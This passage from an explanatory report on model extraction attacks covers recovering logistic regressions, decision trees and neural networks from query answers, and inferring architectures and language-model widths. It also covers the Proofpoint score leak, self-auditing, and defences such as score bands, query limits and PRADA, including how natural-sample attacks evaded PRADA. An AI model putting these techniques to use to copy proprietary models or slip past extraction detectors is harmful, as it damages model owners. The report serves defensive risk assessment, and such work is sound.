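The customer knows the type of model but not the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> or the intercept *b*. Calculating ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) converts a score back to the total, so every score yields a linear equation in these three numbers.

| Input (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Score | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | *b* = 0.50 |
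| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* = 2.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* = −0.50 |

The first equation gives the intercept, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights 2 and −1, so three answers are enough to recover the whole model.

Rounding the scores to two decimals hardly protects the model. From 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the customer would calculate weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and an intercept of 0.49. Rounding affects the labels even less than the weights. The original changes its label where *x*<sub>2</sub> = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5, and the copy where *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1.99*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5. Rounding hides more when a score is close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.9991 becomes 1.00, which shows only that the total is above 5.3. The customer can avoid this by choosing inputs with scores nearer 0.5.

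A logistic regression with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to copy it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most for the models they tested, and each copy agreed with its original on every tested input. The number of training examples doesn't affect the number of queries needed. If the mail filter were a logistic regression with 50,000 features (an invented figure), the customer could send the 50,001 queries in six days. But the customer can submit only messages, not feature values, which makes the attack harder for the reasons given earlier.

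### When the service returns only a label

Suppose the tiny filter now reports only whether the score is at least 0.5. An answer shows which side of the boundary an input is on, but not how far it is from the boundary. The customer can still find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. With *x*<sub>2</sub> fixed at 0, the label changes at *x*<sub>1</sub> = −0.25, and with *x*<sub>1</sub> fixed at 0, it changes at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5. If the customer knows that both points lie between −1 and 1, eleven halvings, at one query each, locate each point to within 0.001. Each search also needs one query to find the label at one end of the interval, so the total is 24 queries instead of three.

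These two points show that *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* are in the ratio 4 to −2 to 1. Their sizes remain unknown, because multiplying all three by ten would change the scores but not the labels. The copy therefore reproduces the labels, which may be all the customer wants. Another decimal place of precision takes only three or four more queries per search.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that a search of this kind works efficiently for any number of features that vary continuously. But many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so there is no interval to halve. They showed that for such a filter, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

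That protects the filter against a full copy more than against evasion. Lowd and Meek's attacker wanted only a message that would pass the filter with few changes. They proved that an efficient search always finds one with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested the search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could change any of 23,000 dictionary words, the median search took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 and 10,000. Some searches took up to 6.5 million queries, and in 16% and 28% of runs the attacker never found a starting point.

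The invented customer's 300,000 queries a month would be enough for the median search in each of these tests. Lowd and Meek left open how well the results of such a search still work when the owner retrains the filter often.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries it takes to copy a model that returns only labels, without scores. Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features took about 2,050 queries on average to copy logistic regressions, 50 times as many as solving equations with the scores. Retraining a copy on inputs it classified with low confidence took 827 queries and gave over 99% agreement. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average for 99.2% agreement on test data. Returning only labels therefore increases the number of queries needed, which deters only attackers for whom the copy isn't worth the extra queries.

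### Copies of commercial models

Tramèr and colleagues also tested two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's, which trained models on customers' data and answered queries to those models. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. The copies agreed with the originals on all tested inputs.

| Service and task | Type of model | Queries | Time | Query charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
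| Amazon, handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon, income prediction | Logistic regression | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML, credit risk | Decision tree | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the model's owner |

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input to assign it to one of a fixed number of leaves, each with a label and a confidence value. An unusually precise confidence value therefore identifies the leaf. The researchers worked out which tests led to each leaf by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the confidence value changed.

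One of the public trees downloaded from BigML and queried locally was a spam classifier with 219 leaves. Copying it took 21,808 queries and achieved 99.7% agreement on test data. This attack relied on the service answering queries with missing features. Without that, the attack took 42,324 queries and reached only 87.2%. Rounding protected trees better than logistic regression. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but the attack on logistic regressions with several classes still did far better with two decimals than with labels alone.

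These results are ten years old and concern small models on services that returned very detailed answers (Amazon gave 16 significant digits). They are a better guide to a company's risk with a simple scoring model than with a large neural network.

### Training a copy on the answers

To copy a larger model, an attacker usually trains a new model on the original's answers instead of solving for its parameters. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) did this with image classifiers in *Knockoff Nets*, without knowing the classifiers' training data, internal design or what their output categories meant. The copies performed well even when the query images came from a different source than the original's training data and the copy had a different architecture. According to the abstract, a reasonable copy of a popular image-analysis service cost as little as $30.

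The conditions favoured the attacker in some respects. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the attack, describes a service that always returns a probability for every category and an attacker who starts from a publicly available pre-trained model. A later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), adds that copies with a different architecture from the original did well if both models had started from pre-trained ones. The attacker also needs suitable inputs. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that attacks generating their own images need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. Someone copying a mail filter would have plenty of suitable inputs, since anyone with an inbox can collect ordinary mail and spam.

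Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. They trained a copy on about 130,000 public images labelled with the classifier's answers, plus others they left unlabelled. On a lenient measure that considers five guesses per image, the copy agreed with the original 88.2% of the time. But a model trained on the same images with their ordinary public labels, without any queries, reached 86.3%. Almost all the agreement therefore came from the copy learning the same task as the original.

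An attacker with few labels can learn much more from each query by also training on unlabeled images. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attacker had the original's training images but not their labels. Using the original's answers for 250 images and learning from the rest without labels, the copy reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the original. Ordinary training reached 86.5% with 4,000 queries.

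However, randomness in training limits how closely an attacker can expect a trained copy to match the original, even with the complete training set. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained the same network on the same pictures of clothing, changing only the random choices made during training. The resulting models agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test images and on only 60% of inputs made of random values.

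### Recovering a neural network exactly

To get past that limit, an attacker must calculate the parameters directly. Most research on how to do this concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line, until some neuron switches on or off and the rate changes. By measuring that change in every direction, an attacker can calculate the neuron's weights, apart from their scale and overall sign, and can then find the sign with further queries.

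Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one layer of such neurons. Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and copying one with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million. The smaller copy agreed with the original on every test image, and the larger on 99.98% of them. At 10,000 queries a day, copying the larger network would take 120 days, and the invented company would retrain its filter about four times in that period. The attack needed the network's raw outputs as 64-bit numbers, and the researchers say it fails if the service rounds or withholds them.

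*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treated copying a model as a kind of codebreaking and recovered networks with two hidden layers, though with only 620 parameters. The main obstacle was determining the signs, because the method had to try almost every combination. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a fast way to determine them, which made it possible to attack a network of about 1.25 million parameters. The same year, Chen and colleagues recovered networks from labels alone, but only with up to four hidden neurons.

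Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed that restriction in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). Labels change only at the decision boundary, which is made of flat pieces. The researchers follow the boundary until it bends, because a bend means that a neuron has just switched on or off. Using a single server, they recovered all 935,370 parameters of a network with four hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. Chen's method would have needed about 2<sup>256</sup> steps.

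"Polynomial time" in the paper's title means that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this is always true. A neuron that is almost always active leaves hardly any bends to find, and a single such neuron can block the attack. Seeing it switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The 2025 paper proposes recovering these neurons from their effects on later layers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the boundary's shape, but they considered such neurons unlikely in a normally trained network.

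Four papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* applies label-only recovery to LeNet-5, a small, early image network that is not fully connected. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* address attackers who don't know a network's layout (the next section covers ways to infer it). *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* attacks a training method that its designers presented as the first defence against exact recovery.

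These methods are still far from being able to copy a large deployed model. The classifier trained on Instagram images had about 200 times as many parameters as the network that Carlini and colleagues recovered, and large language models have thousands of times as many. The attacks also require very fine control over the input, such as changing a number by a millionth, which isn't possible with the words in an email. Services often replace the model regularly and surround it with other software, which makes its answers harder to interpret.

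Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some small networks are practically impossible to recover exactly, because they differ from one another only on a tiny part of the input space. If each input can take 256 values, a network with 30 hidden neurons can require about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. Anyone designing an efficient attack therefore has to assume that the target is not one of these networks. Owners can take little reassurance from the proof, though, because its networks were constructed to be hard to recover, and a trained filter may be much easier.

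### The Proofpoint scores

In 2019, researchers showed that a commercial mail filter could reveal enough to be copied, even without offering a query service. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could build a "copy-cat" model by collecting the scores that Proofpoint Email Protection wrote into email headers, then use insights from the copy to write malicious emails that received better scores. Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-10610 · Proofpoint · Proofpoint Email Protection* (2020) credits the discovery to Nick Landers and one other researcher, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* links to slides from a talk at the DerbyCon security conference.

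The scores could reach outsiders through bounce messages. If somebody wrote to an address that didn't exist, another mail system behind the filter might return the message with the header still attached. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends rejecting mail to invalid addresses before it reaches that system. Customers can also stop adding the header, which Proofpoint says doesn't make the filter less effective.

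Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the researchers had modelled an interim score from one spam engine, and that the product didn't use this score directly to block spam. It added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers used a second engine that adapted to each recipient. These are the vendor's own claims, but they plausibly explain why a copy of one component might predict the whole product's decisions poorly. The copy could still have been useful, because a word that lowers one engine's score may well have a similar effect on others. None of these entries includes a figure for how often the copy agreed with the original, or any report of criminals using the method.

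Given this case, the invented company should correct its access table, which lists only indirect signs of the filter's decision, such as a reply, as visible to an outside sender. The company should send test messages from an outside account, including some to addresses that don't exist, and check whether any score comes back.

### Auditing one's own model

A company can estimate its exposure by asking a tester to copy its filter under realistic conditions. The tester should use a separate installation, so that the queries don't slow down the real filter or enter its training data.

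1. **Agree on a query budget and the form of the answers.** The access table supplies both. For the invented customer, that means up to 300,000 queries, a month's allowance, with a label and a score for each. The tester should also record results at smaller budgets, such as 10,000, and repeat the test with labels only.
2. **Separate the data.** *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses 60% of each dataset to train the original, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. This split is generous to the attacker, whose messages come from the same source as the training data. A second run with public mail would show how much that matters.
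3. **Train a baseline without queries.** It should have the same design as the copy and learn from the same messages, but with labels that the attacker could get elsewhere, for instance from a public spam collection or by hand. The difference between the baseline and the copy is what the queries gave away.
4. **Retrain the original with different random choices.** Its agreement with the first version shows roughly how close any trained copy could come.
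5. **Measure agreement on the messages that matter.** Harmless mail dominates overall agreement, just as it dominates overall accuracy. A better measure is the number of messages that both models flag, divided by the number that at least one of them flags.

All the figures in the table are invented. The filter flags 1,949 of a day's million messages. One of the other models never flags anything, and the rest flag 1,900 each.

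| Model | Messages flagged by both | Overall agreement | Agreement on flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 99.81% | 0% |
| Baseline without queries | 1,200 | 99.86% | 45% |
| Copy after 10,000 queries | 1,350 | 99.89% | 54% |
| Copy after 300,000 queries | 1,600 | 99.94% | 71% |
| Original, retrained | 1,750 | 99.97% | 83% |

The baseline is 38 percentage points below the retrained original. A day's queries close about a quarter of that gap and a month's queries about two-thirds. If the company cares mainly about competitors, it should also compare each model's accuracy with the cost of building one independently.

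To judge the risk of evasion, the tester can run a fresh set of malicious messages through the copy and note which ones it passes. If the filter, which misses 5% of all malicious mail, misses 60% of the messages that the copy passes, the copy is a useful guide for an attacker. The tester should run the same test on the baseline, because some messages are hard for any filter to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues also compare models on inputs chosen uniformly at random, which can reveal differences that ordinary mail doesn't.

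A poor copy doesn't prove that the filter is safe, since the tester may have used a weak method. In the CIFAR-10 test, an auditor who tried only ordinary training would have badly underestimated the risk. The company should treat the result as a minimum estimate of how closely the filter can be copied, repeat the audit when it changes the filter's design or how much detail the filter's answers give, and guard the tester's copies as carefully as the filter.

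## Estimating what probing reveals about a model's structure

Most methods for calculating a neural network's parameters from its answers require the attacker to know how the network is laid out. A network's structure includes its family (such as a particular network design), the number and kind of its layers, their width (how many numbers a layer passes on), and the training settings its owner chose. An attacker who knew all of this would still need the parameters to run the model.

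A leak can still harm the owner. An attacker who knows the design can train a more similar copy, and inputs that fool the copy are more likely to fool the original. A competitor can use the width and number of layers to estimate what the model costs to run. Finding good training settings may also take many trial runs, and anyone who obtains the settings saves the expense of those runs.

### Using attacks as a test

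Inputs crafted to fool models from one family tend to fool other models in that family more often than models outside it. An attacker can send such inputs to an unknown model and infer its family from which ones succeed.

Suppose the invented mail filter belongs to one of five equally likely families, A to E. The attacker has a probe, an altered message that fools models in family A 80% of the time and all others 20% of the time (invented figures). If the probe succeeds, Bayes' theorem gives

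$$P(A \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 50\%$$

A second, independent success raises this to 80%. The arithmetic is easier with odds, because each success multiplies the odds of family A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4.

| Results so far | Odds of family A | Probability of family A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One success | 1 to 1 | 50% |
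| Two successes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three successes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One failure | 1 to 16 | 6% |

These numbers are too optimistic if the probes resemble each other. If the second probe is the first with one word changed, it will usually succeed whenever the first did, whatever family the model belongs to. Suppose that after a first success, the second probe fools models in family A 95% of the time and other models 80% of the time. A second success then raises the probability that the model is in family A from 50% to only 54%.

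If the company averages the scores of a model from family A and one from family B, the probes might fool the combination half the time. Five successes and five failures cancel out, so after ten probes the attacker is back at 20%. The calculation also covers only five families, so their probabilities add up to 100% even when the target is a combination or belongs to a sixth family.

Updates make old results less useful. Suppose the attacker puts the probability of family A at 50% after one success, then learns that there is an even chance that the company has since switched to a family picked at random. The probability falls to 35%, and another success raises it to 68%, instead of the 80% it would have reached without the possible switch.

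Real probes also distinguish families less sharply than the invented one. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh et al. altered photographs to fool 19 public image classifiers from five families. Images made to fool one family, DenseNet, misled other DenseNets 90% of the time, but they also misled the other four families 58% to 76% of the time. The classifiers got 28% to 38% of the unaltered photographs wrong. If all five families were equally likely, one DenseNet image fooling an unknown classifier would raise the probability that it was a DenseNet from 20% to 25%, and reaching 80% would take 11 independent successes in a row. Images made to fool VGG networks could not distinguish that family from a close relative, because they misled both 96% of the time.

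Testing whether an input causes a particular mistake, rather than any mistake, may separate model families better. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that inputs meant to cause any mistake transfer easily between designs, but inputs meant to cause a particular mistake almost never caused it on another design unless the attacker had crafted them against several models at once. However, a mail filter that only labels messages malicious or harmless can make just one kind of mistake on a given message, so the attacker learns less from this test.

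### Reading the structure from ordinary answers

*FBI* (2022) reports that, in tests on more than 1,000 image classifiers, unaltered images were enough to identify models with high success rates. A defender would find such queries harder to spot than strange or altered inputs.

Oh and colleagues had also worked mostly with ordinary images. They trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, varying the layers, the training method and the share of the data each network saw. The training took 40 days on one graphics processor. They discarded the less accurate networks and added some combinations of the rest, which gave them 11,282. They then trained a "metamodel" on 5,000 of these to predict 12 properties of a network from its answers to 100 images, and tested it on 1,000 others.

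| What the metamodel received | Average accuracy over 12 properties |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 34.9% |
| The most likely digit | 39.5% |
| The least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| A probability for every digit | 73.4% |
| The same, for images designed to reveal the properties | 80.1% |

Given a network's output probabilities for ordinary images, the metamodel correctly determined whether the network had one common kind of layer 94.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It also identified which of three training algorithms the owner used 71.8% of the time. It was much worse at telling whether a network was several networks combined (54.0%, against 50% for guessing). But those combinations contained networks of identical design, so the test doesn't show how well a mixture of designs would hide its components.

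Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single labels already reveal a great deal, but their figures support this only for the least likely digit, which few services would return. With ordinary images, an attacker who saw only the most likely digit did hardly better than guessing. One specially designed image per property raised average accuracy to 52.7% with that label alone, so a service that returns only labels can still leak information about its model to an attacker who chooses the inputs.

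The metamodel kept 77% of its advantage over guessing even when the tested networks had more layers than any it had trained on. *DREAM* (2024) extends the method to targets that work on a different kind of data from the attacker's own models.

For the 19 larger image classifiers, the metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time after 100 queries and 94.8% after 1,000, compared with 20% for random guessing. The attacker in this test already knew that the right family was one of five, and had other members of each family to learn from.

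### Recovering a training setting

Someone who knows the training data can sometimes calculate a setting exactly. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) does this for λ, the weight on the penalty for complicated classifiers in the training formula given earlier. Training ends at or near the parameters where the total of loss and penalty is lowest. There, a small change in any parameter barely changes the total, which gives one equation per parameter, with λ as the unknown.

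A model with a single weight *w* shows how this works. Suppose it has two training examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct outputs 2 and 4. Training minimises

$$(2-w)^2 + (4-2w)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the slope to zero gives λ = 10/*w* − 5. If the finished model has *w* = 1, its owner must have used λ = 5. A larger model provides many equations for one unknown, so the attacker takes the value that fits them best. In Wang and Gong's tests on several kinds of regression, the estimates were off by less than 0.01%.

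They also tried the method on the Amazon service described earlier, where customers pay for the computation. Finding a good λ was the expensive part.

| Way of training the model | Cost | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search for λ on all the training data | $1.02 | None (baseline) |
| Search for λ on 15% of the data and train on the same 15% | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Search on 3%, calculate the λ used, then train on all the data with it | $0.16 | 0.92% |

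The third method included 200 queries to copy the small model's parameters, since Amazon didn't disclose them. Rounding the parameters before release makes the estimate of λ less accurate, but it doesn't protect every type of model. For one kind of regression, the error stayed below about 0.1% even when the parameters were rounded to one decimal place.

Wang and Gong assume that the attacker has all the training data and knows the learning algorithm. Their attack therefore fits a training service much better than the invented mail filter, where the customer has none of the training data and even the data supplier has only 30% of it.

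### The width of commercial language models

In 2024 two teams independently found a way to measure the width of language models that companies offered only through a query interface. A language model turns the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the width of its last hidden layer. It then multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens.

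The scores therefore vary much less than they appear to. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, every answer is a list of five scores, but all the lists are mixtures of the same two patterns. Once an attacker has two independent answers, every further answer is a combination of them. An attacker can find a model's width by collecting answers until new ones are only combinations of earlier ones, then counting the independent answers. In practice, rounding errors make this count unclear, so the researchers looked for the point where the contribution of each further pattern drops sharply.

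In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, so the researchers could bring each token into the top five in turn.

| OpenAI model | Width | Approximate cost of the queries |
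|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the final matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Their measurement pointed to between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose the lower number because widths are traditionally powers of two and because faulty answers can only make a model look wider. Their reasoning is reasonable but not conclusive, since babbage-002's width isn't a power of two, and 4,608 (nine times 512) would fit the measurement without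 any faulty answers. They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, as other models with a width of 4,096 do. This figure is even less certain because it depends on the width estimate.

Both teams doubted that revealing the width alone does a provider much harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, though they worried that somebody might extend the attack to more layers. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should not restrict their interfaces, because the same measurements let customers notice when a provider has quietly changed a model. Google and OpenAI still restricted theirs. This also limits honest users, who had adjusted the scores to block unwanted words, for example.

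This method would not work on the invented filter, because it needs each answer to contain more numbers than the layer's width, and the filter returns only one score.

### Estimates after the restrictions

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by 2026 most commercial providers returned the score of only the token the model had picked, and no longer let users adjust scores. Their attack works within those limits. It sends the same unusual prompts repeatedly, so that the model picks many different tokens, until it has scores for a large set of tokens under many prompts. It then estimates the model's width from those scores.

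In tests on 32 openly available models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error is large because designers choose from a small number of widths. For example, the two smallest LLaMA models have widths of 4,096 and 5,120, which differ by 25%.

The attack is also expensive. It typically took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. It needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method did for comparable accuracy. Attackers can still estimate the width despite the restrictions, but few would pay that much for a rough number.

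Ellis and colleagues also used response times to estimate a model's number of layers and parameters. With a very long prompt, the delay before the first token depends mainly on the prompt's length and the model's width and number of layers. They measured this delay on models of known size, fitted a formula, and applied it to other models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, both estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when the width was known. They ran the models on their own equipment. A commercial service would be harder to time because its hardware is unknown and it also handles other customers' traffic.

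Two other methods from 2026 need only a model's text output. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasons that a model has to store obscure facts somewhere, so one that stores more of them probably has more parameters. Li tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions and fitted a line relating their test scores to their size. The 90% interval for a new model extends about threefold in either direction, so an estimate of 30 billion parameters means roughly 10 to 90 billion. A model that refuses to answer will look smaller than it is. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, sets lower bounds on size by checking how well a model continues well-known texts. Limiting access to a model's output scores doesn't affect either method, because a provider can't hide what its model has memorized and still sell its answers.

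*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the scores can also expose a narrow layer just before the last one. This is still very far from revealing the layout of a whole model.

### Leaks outside the answers

Limits on what an interface returns don't stop leaks through timing, power use or memory traffic, all of which vary with the layers a machine is computing. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) recovered network designs from such hardware signals, and images crafted using the recovered design fooled the target much more often. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who shared a server with a language model recovered the size of every hidden layer. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) also lists published graphs of the training loss among the sources from which attackers can infer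 a design. The invented company can deal with timing leaks fairly easily by returning every answer after the same fixed delay, provided the filter always finishes within it. Power and memory signals matter mainly if an attacker can handle the device or run programs on the same machine, so they are a concern if the company ships the filter inside a product or rents shared servers.

### What secrecy is worth

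Oh and colleagues measured how much knowing an image classifier's family helps an attacker. Without that knowledge, the attacker crafted images against several families at once and caused mistakes 82.2% of the time. Using the metamodel's guess of the family raised this to 85.7%, and full access to the target's parameters raised it to 100%. Hiding the family therefore reduced the attacker's success by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 14.3 for hiding the parameters.

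Secrecy protects a model even less if its owner adapted a public one, as almost half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey had. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) shows how to identify the public model underneath a classifier from the classifier's output labels alone. The attacker can then download the public model's parameters for free.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a download helps an attacker. They built 352 image classifiers on public models from 21 families and compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge in about 20,000 pairings. An attacker who had only the public model did about as well as one who knew every other detail of how the owner had adapted it. The simplest attack altered an image to change the public model's internal description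 of it as much as possible. This attack beat a strong method that relied on queries to the target, and often came close to attacks with full access.

These results are for images, which an attacker can alter much more finely than the words of an email, so the effect on a mail filter may be smaller. But the invented company would be unwise to count on that. If five public text models are commonly used to filter mail, an attacker can download all five and keep the messages that get past most of them, without knowing which one the company uses.

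The company can still leave the name of the underlying model out of its documentation, since that takes almost no effort. It should not put much effort into protecting the name, and it should test the filter against attackers who know which model it uses. A tester can craft messages against the public model alone and count how many get past the finished filter. If many do, the company needs to change the filter, for example by adding a second model of a different design or features that the sender can't control.

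## Detecting and limiting extraction

Keeping the filter's design secret does little to protect the invented company, so to make copying harder it has to limit what customers can ask and what they get back. Every limit also makes the service less useful to honest customers, because they use the same interface as a copier.

### What each answer contains

The company could stop returning scores, but an attacker may still be able to copy the model from labels alone. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy a logistic regression from labels alone, which is only about a fifth of the hypothetical customer's daily allowance.

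Honest customers would lose a lot if the filter returned only labels, without scores. Suppose it flags 40 of a customer's messages a day, 20 of them malicious, and the customer's staff have time to investigate ten. (All figures for the filter, its customers and their accounts are invented.) With scores, the staff can start with the ten highest, of which nine might be malicious, but with only labels they have to pick ten at random and will find about five.

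A compromise is to return one of three bands, such as "suspicious", "very suspicious" and "almost certainly malicious". If 12 of the 40 messages are in the top band, the staff can pick their ten from those. A copier learns only slightly more from a band than from a label, because each answer still shows only which side of a boundary a message is on. Rounding scores to two decimals protects so little because it amounts to using about a hundred bands.

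The company could instead add small errors to the scores. The error should depend only on the message and a secret key. Otherwise, anyone could submit the same message repeatedly and average out the errors. But honest customers would rank some messages wrongly. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, a customer comparing two messages with true scores of 0.70 and 0.74 will see them in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

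Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who had designed the Knockoff Nets attack, later proposed choosing the errors added to a model's scores so that they mislead a copy during training. They reported that this raised the copy's error rate up to 85-fold, with minimal harm to honest users. But if the most likely label stays correct, a copier can ignore the scores and train on the labels.

For the mail filter, score bands seem the best default. The company can give exact scores only to customers who explain why they need them and sign a contract that forbids copying.

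### Query limits

A lower daily limit slows a copier down. If the company cut it from 10,000 queries to 1,000, the 300,000 queries in the hypothetical audit would take 300 days instead of 30, and the company would retrain its filter about ten times in that period. But an honest customer with 5,000 messages a day could screen only 1,000 of them. Basing the limit on the number of mailboxes a customer pays for would be fairer, since a copier would have to buy mailboxes it doesn't need.

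Query limits on individual accounts fail when an attacker can easily open new accounts, unless the company can link them. At 100 queries a day per account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can send 100,000 queries a day, or a million in ten days. If the company links the accounts and applies a single limit of 100 queries a day to the whole group, the same million queries take 10,000 days, or more than 27 years.

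### Unusual queries

Another approach is to analyse the queries themselves. Mika Juuti, Sebastian Szyller and colleagues proposed an early version, PRADA, in 2018. For each new query, PRADA finds the most similar earlier query from the same client that received the same label, and records the distance between them. In the researchers' tests, an honest client's distances roughly followed a bell curve. The extraction attacks known at the time produced many queries by slightly altering earlier ones, so their distances clustered around unusual values. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the distances no longer fit a bell curve. It detected all the attacks the researchers tried, with no false positives.

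But those attacks were easy to recognise because of how they generated their queries. In 2020 Soham Pal and colleagues reported that an attack using examples selected from public image and text collections evaded PRADA. A public photograph or email looks much like something an honest customer would submit. PRADA also examines each client separately, so it doesn't solve the problem of linked accounts.

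The method would probably also raise false alarms on mail. If a newsletter reaches 300 employees of an honest customer, the filter receives 300 nearly identical messages, and the distances between them don't follow a bell curve. The invented company could use such a test to choose accounts for an analyst to review, but it shouldn't block anyone on that basis.

### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

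The best-documented extraction campaigns targeted language models and used distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Distillation is also an ordinary way to build a smaller or cheaper model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives two examples of authorised use. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distilling its models.

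The difference is whether the model's developer permits the distillation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged that the distillation they detected breached their terms of service. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the Olmo language models, instead calls distillation through commercial interfaces a long-standing grey area. It adds that Olmo itself learned from a mix of open and closed models, and that Elon Musk's court case with OpenAI revealed that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

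A defender can't tell from the requests alone whether distillation is authorised, because a customer with permission may send the same requests as one without it. The invented company should state in its contracts whether customers may train anything on the filter's labels, and keep a list of those who may. Otherwise its analysts will spend their time investigating customers who have permission.

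### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities of its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

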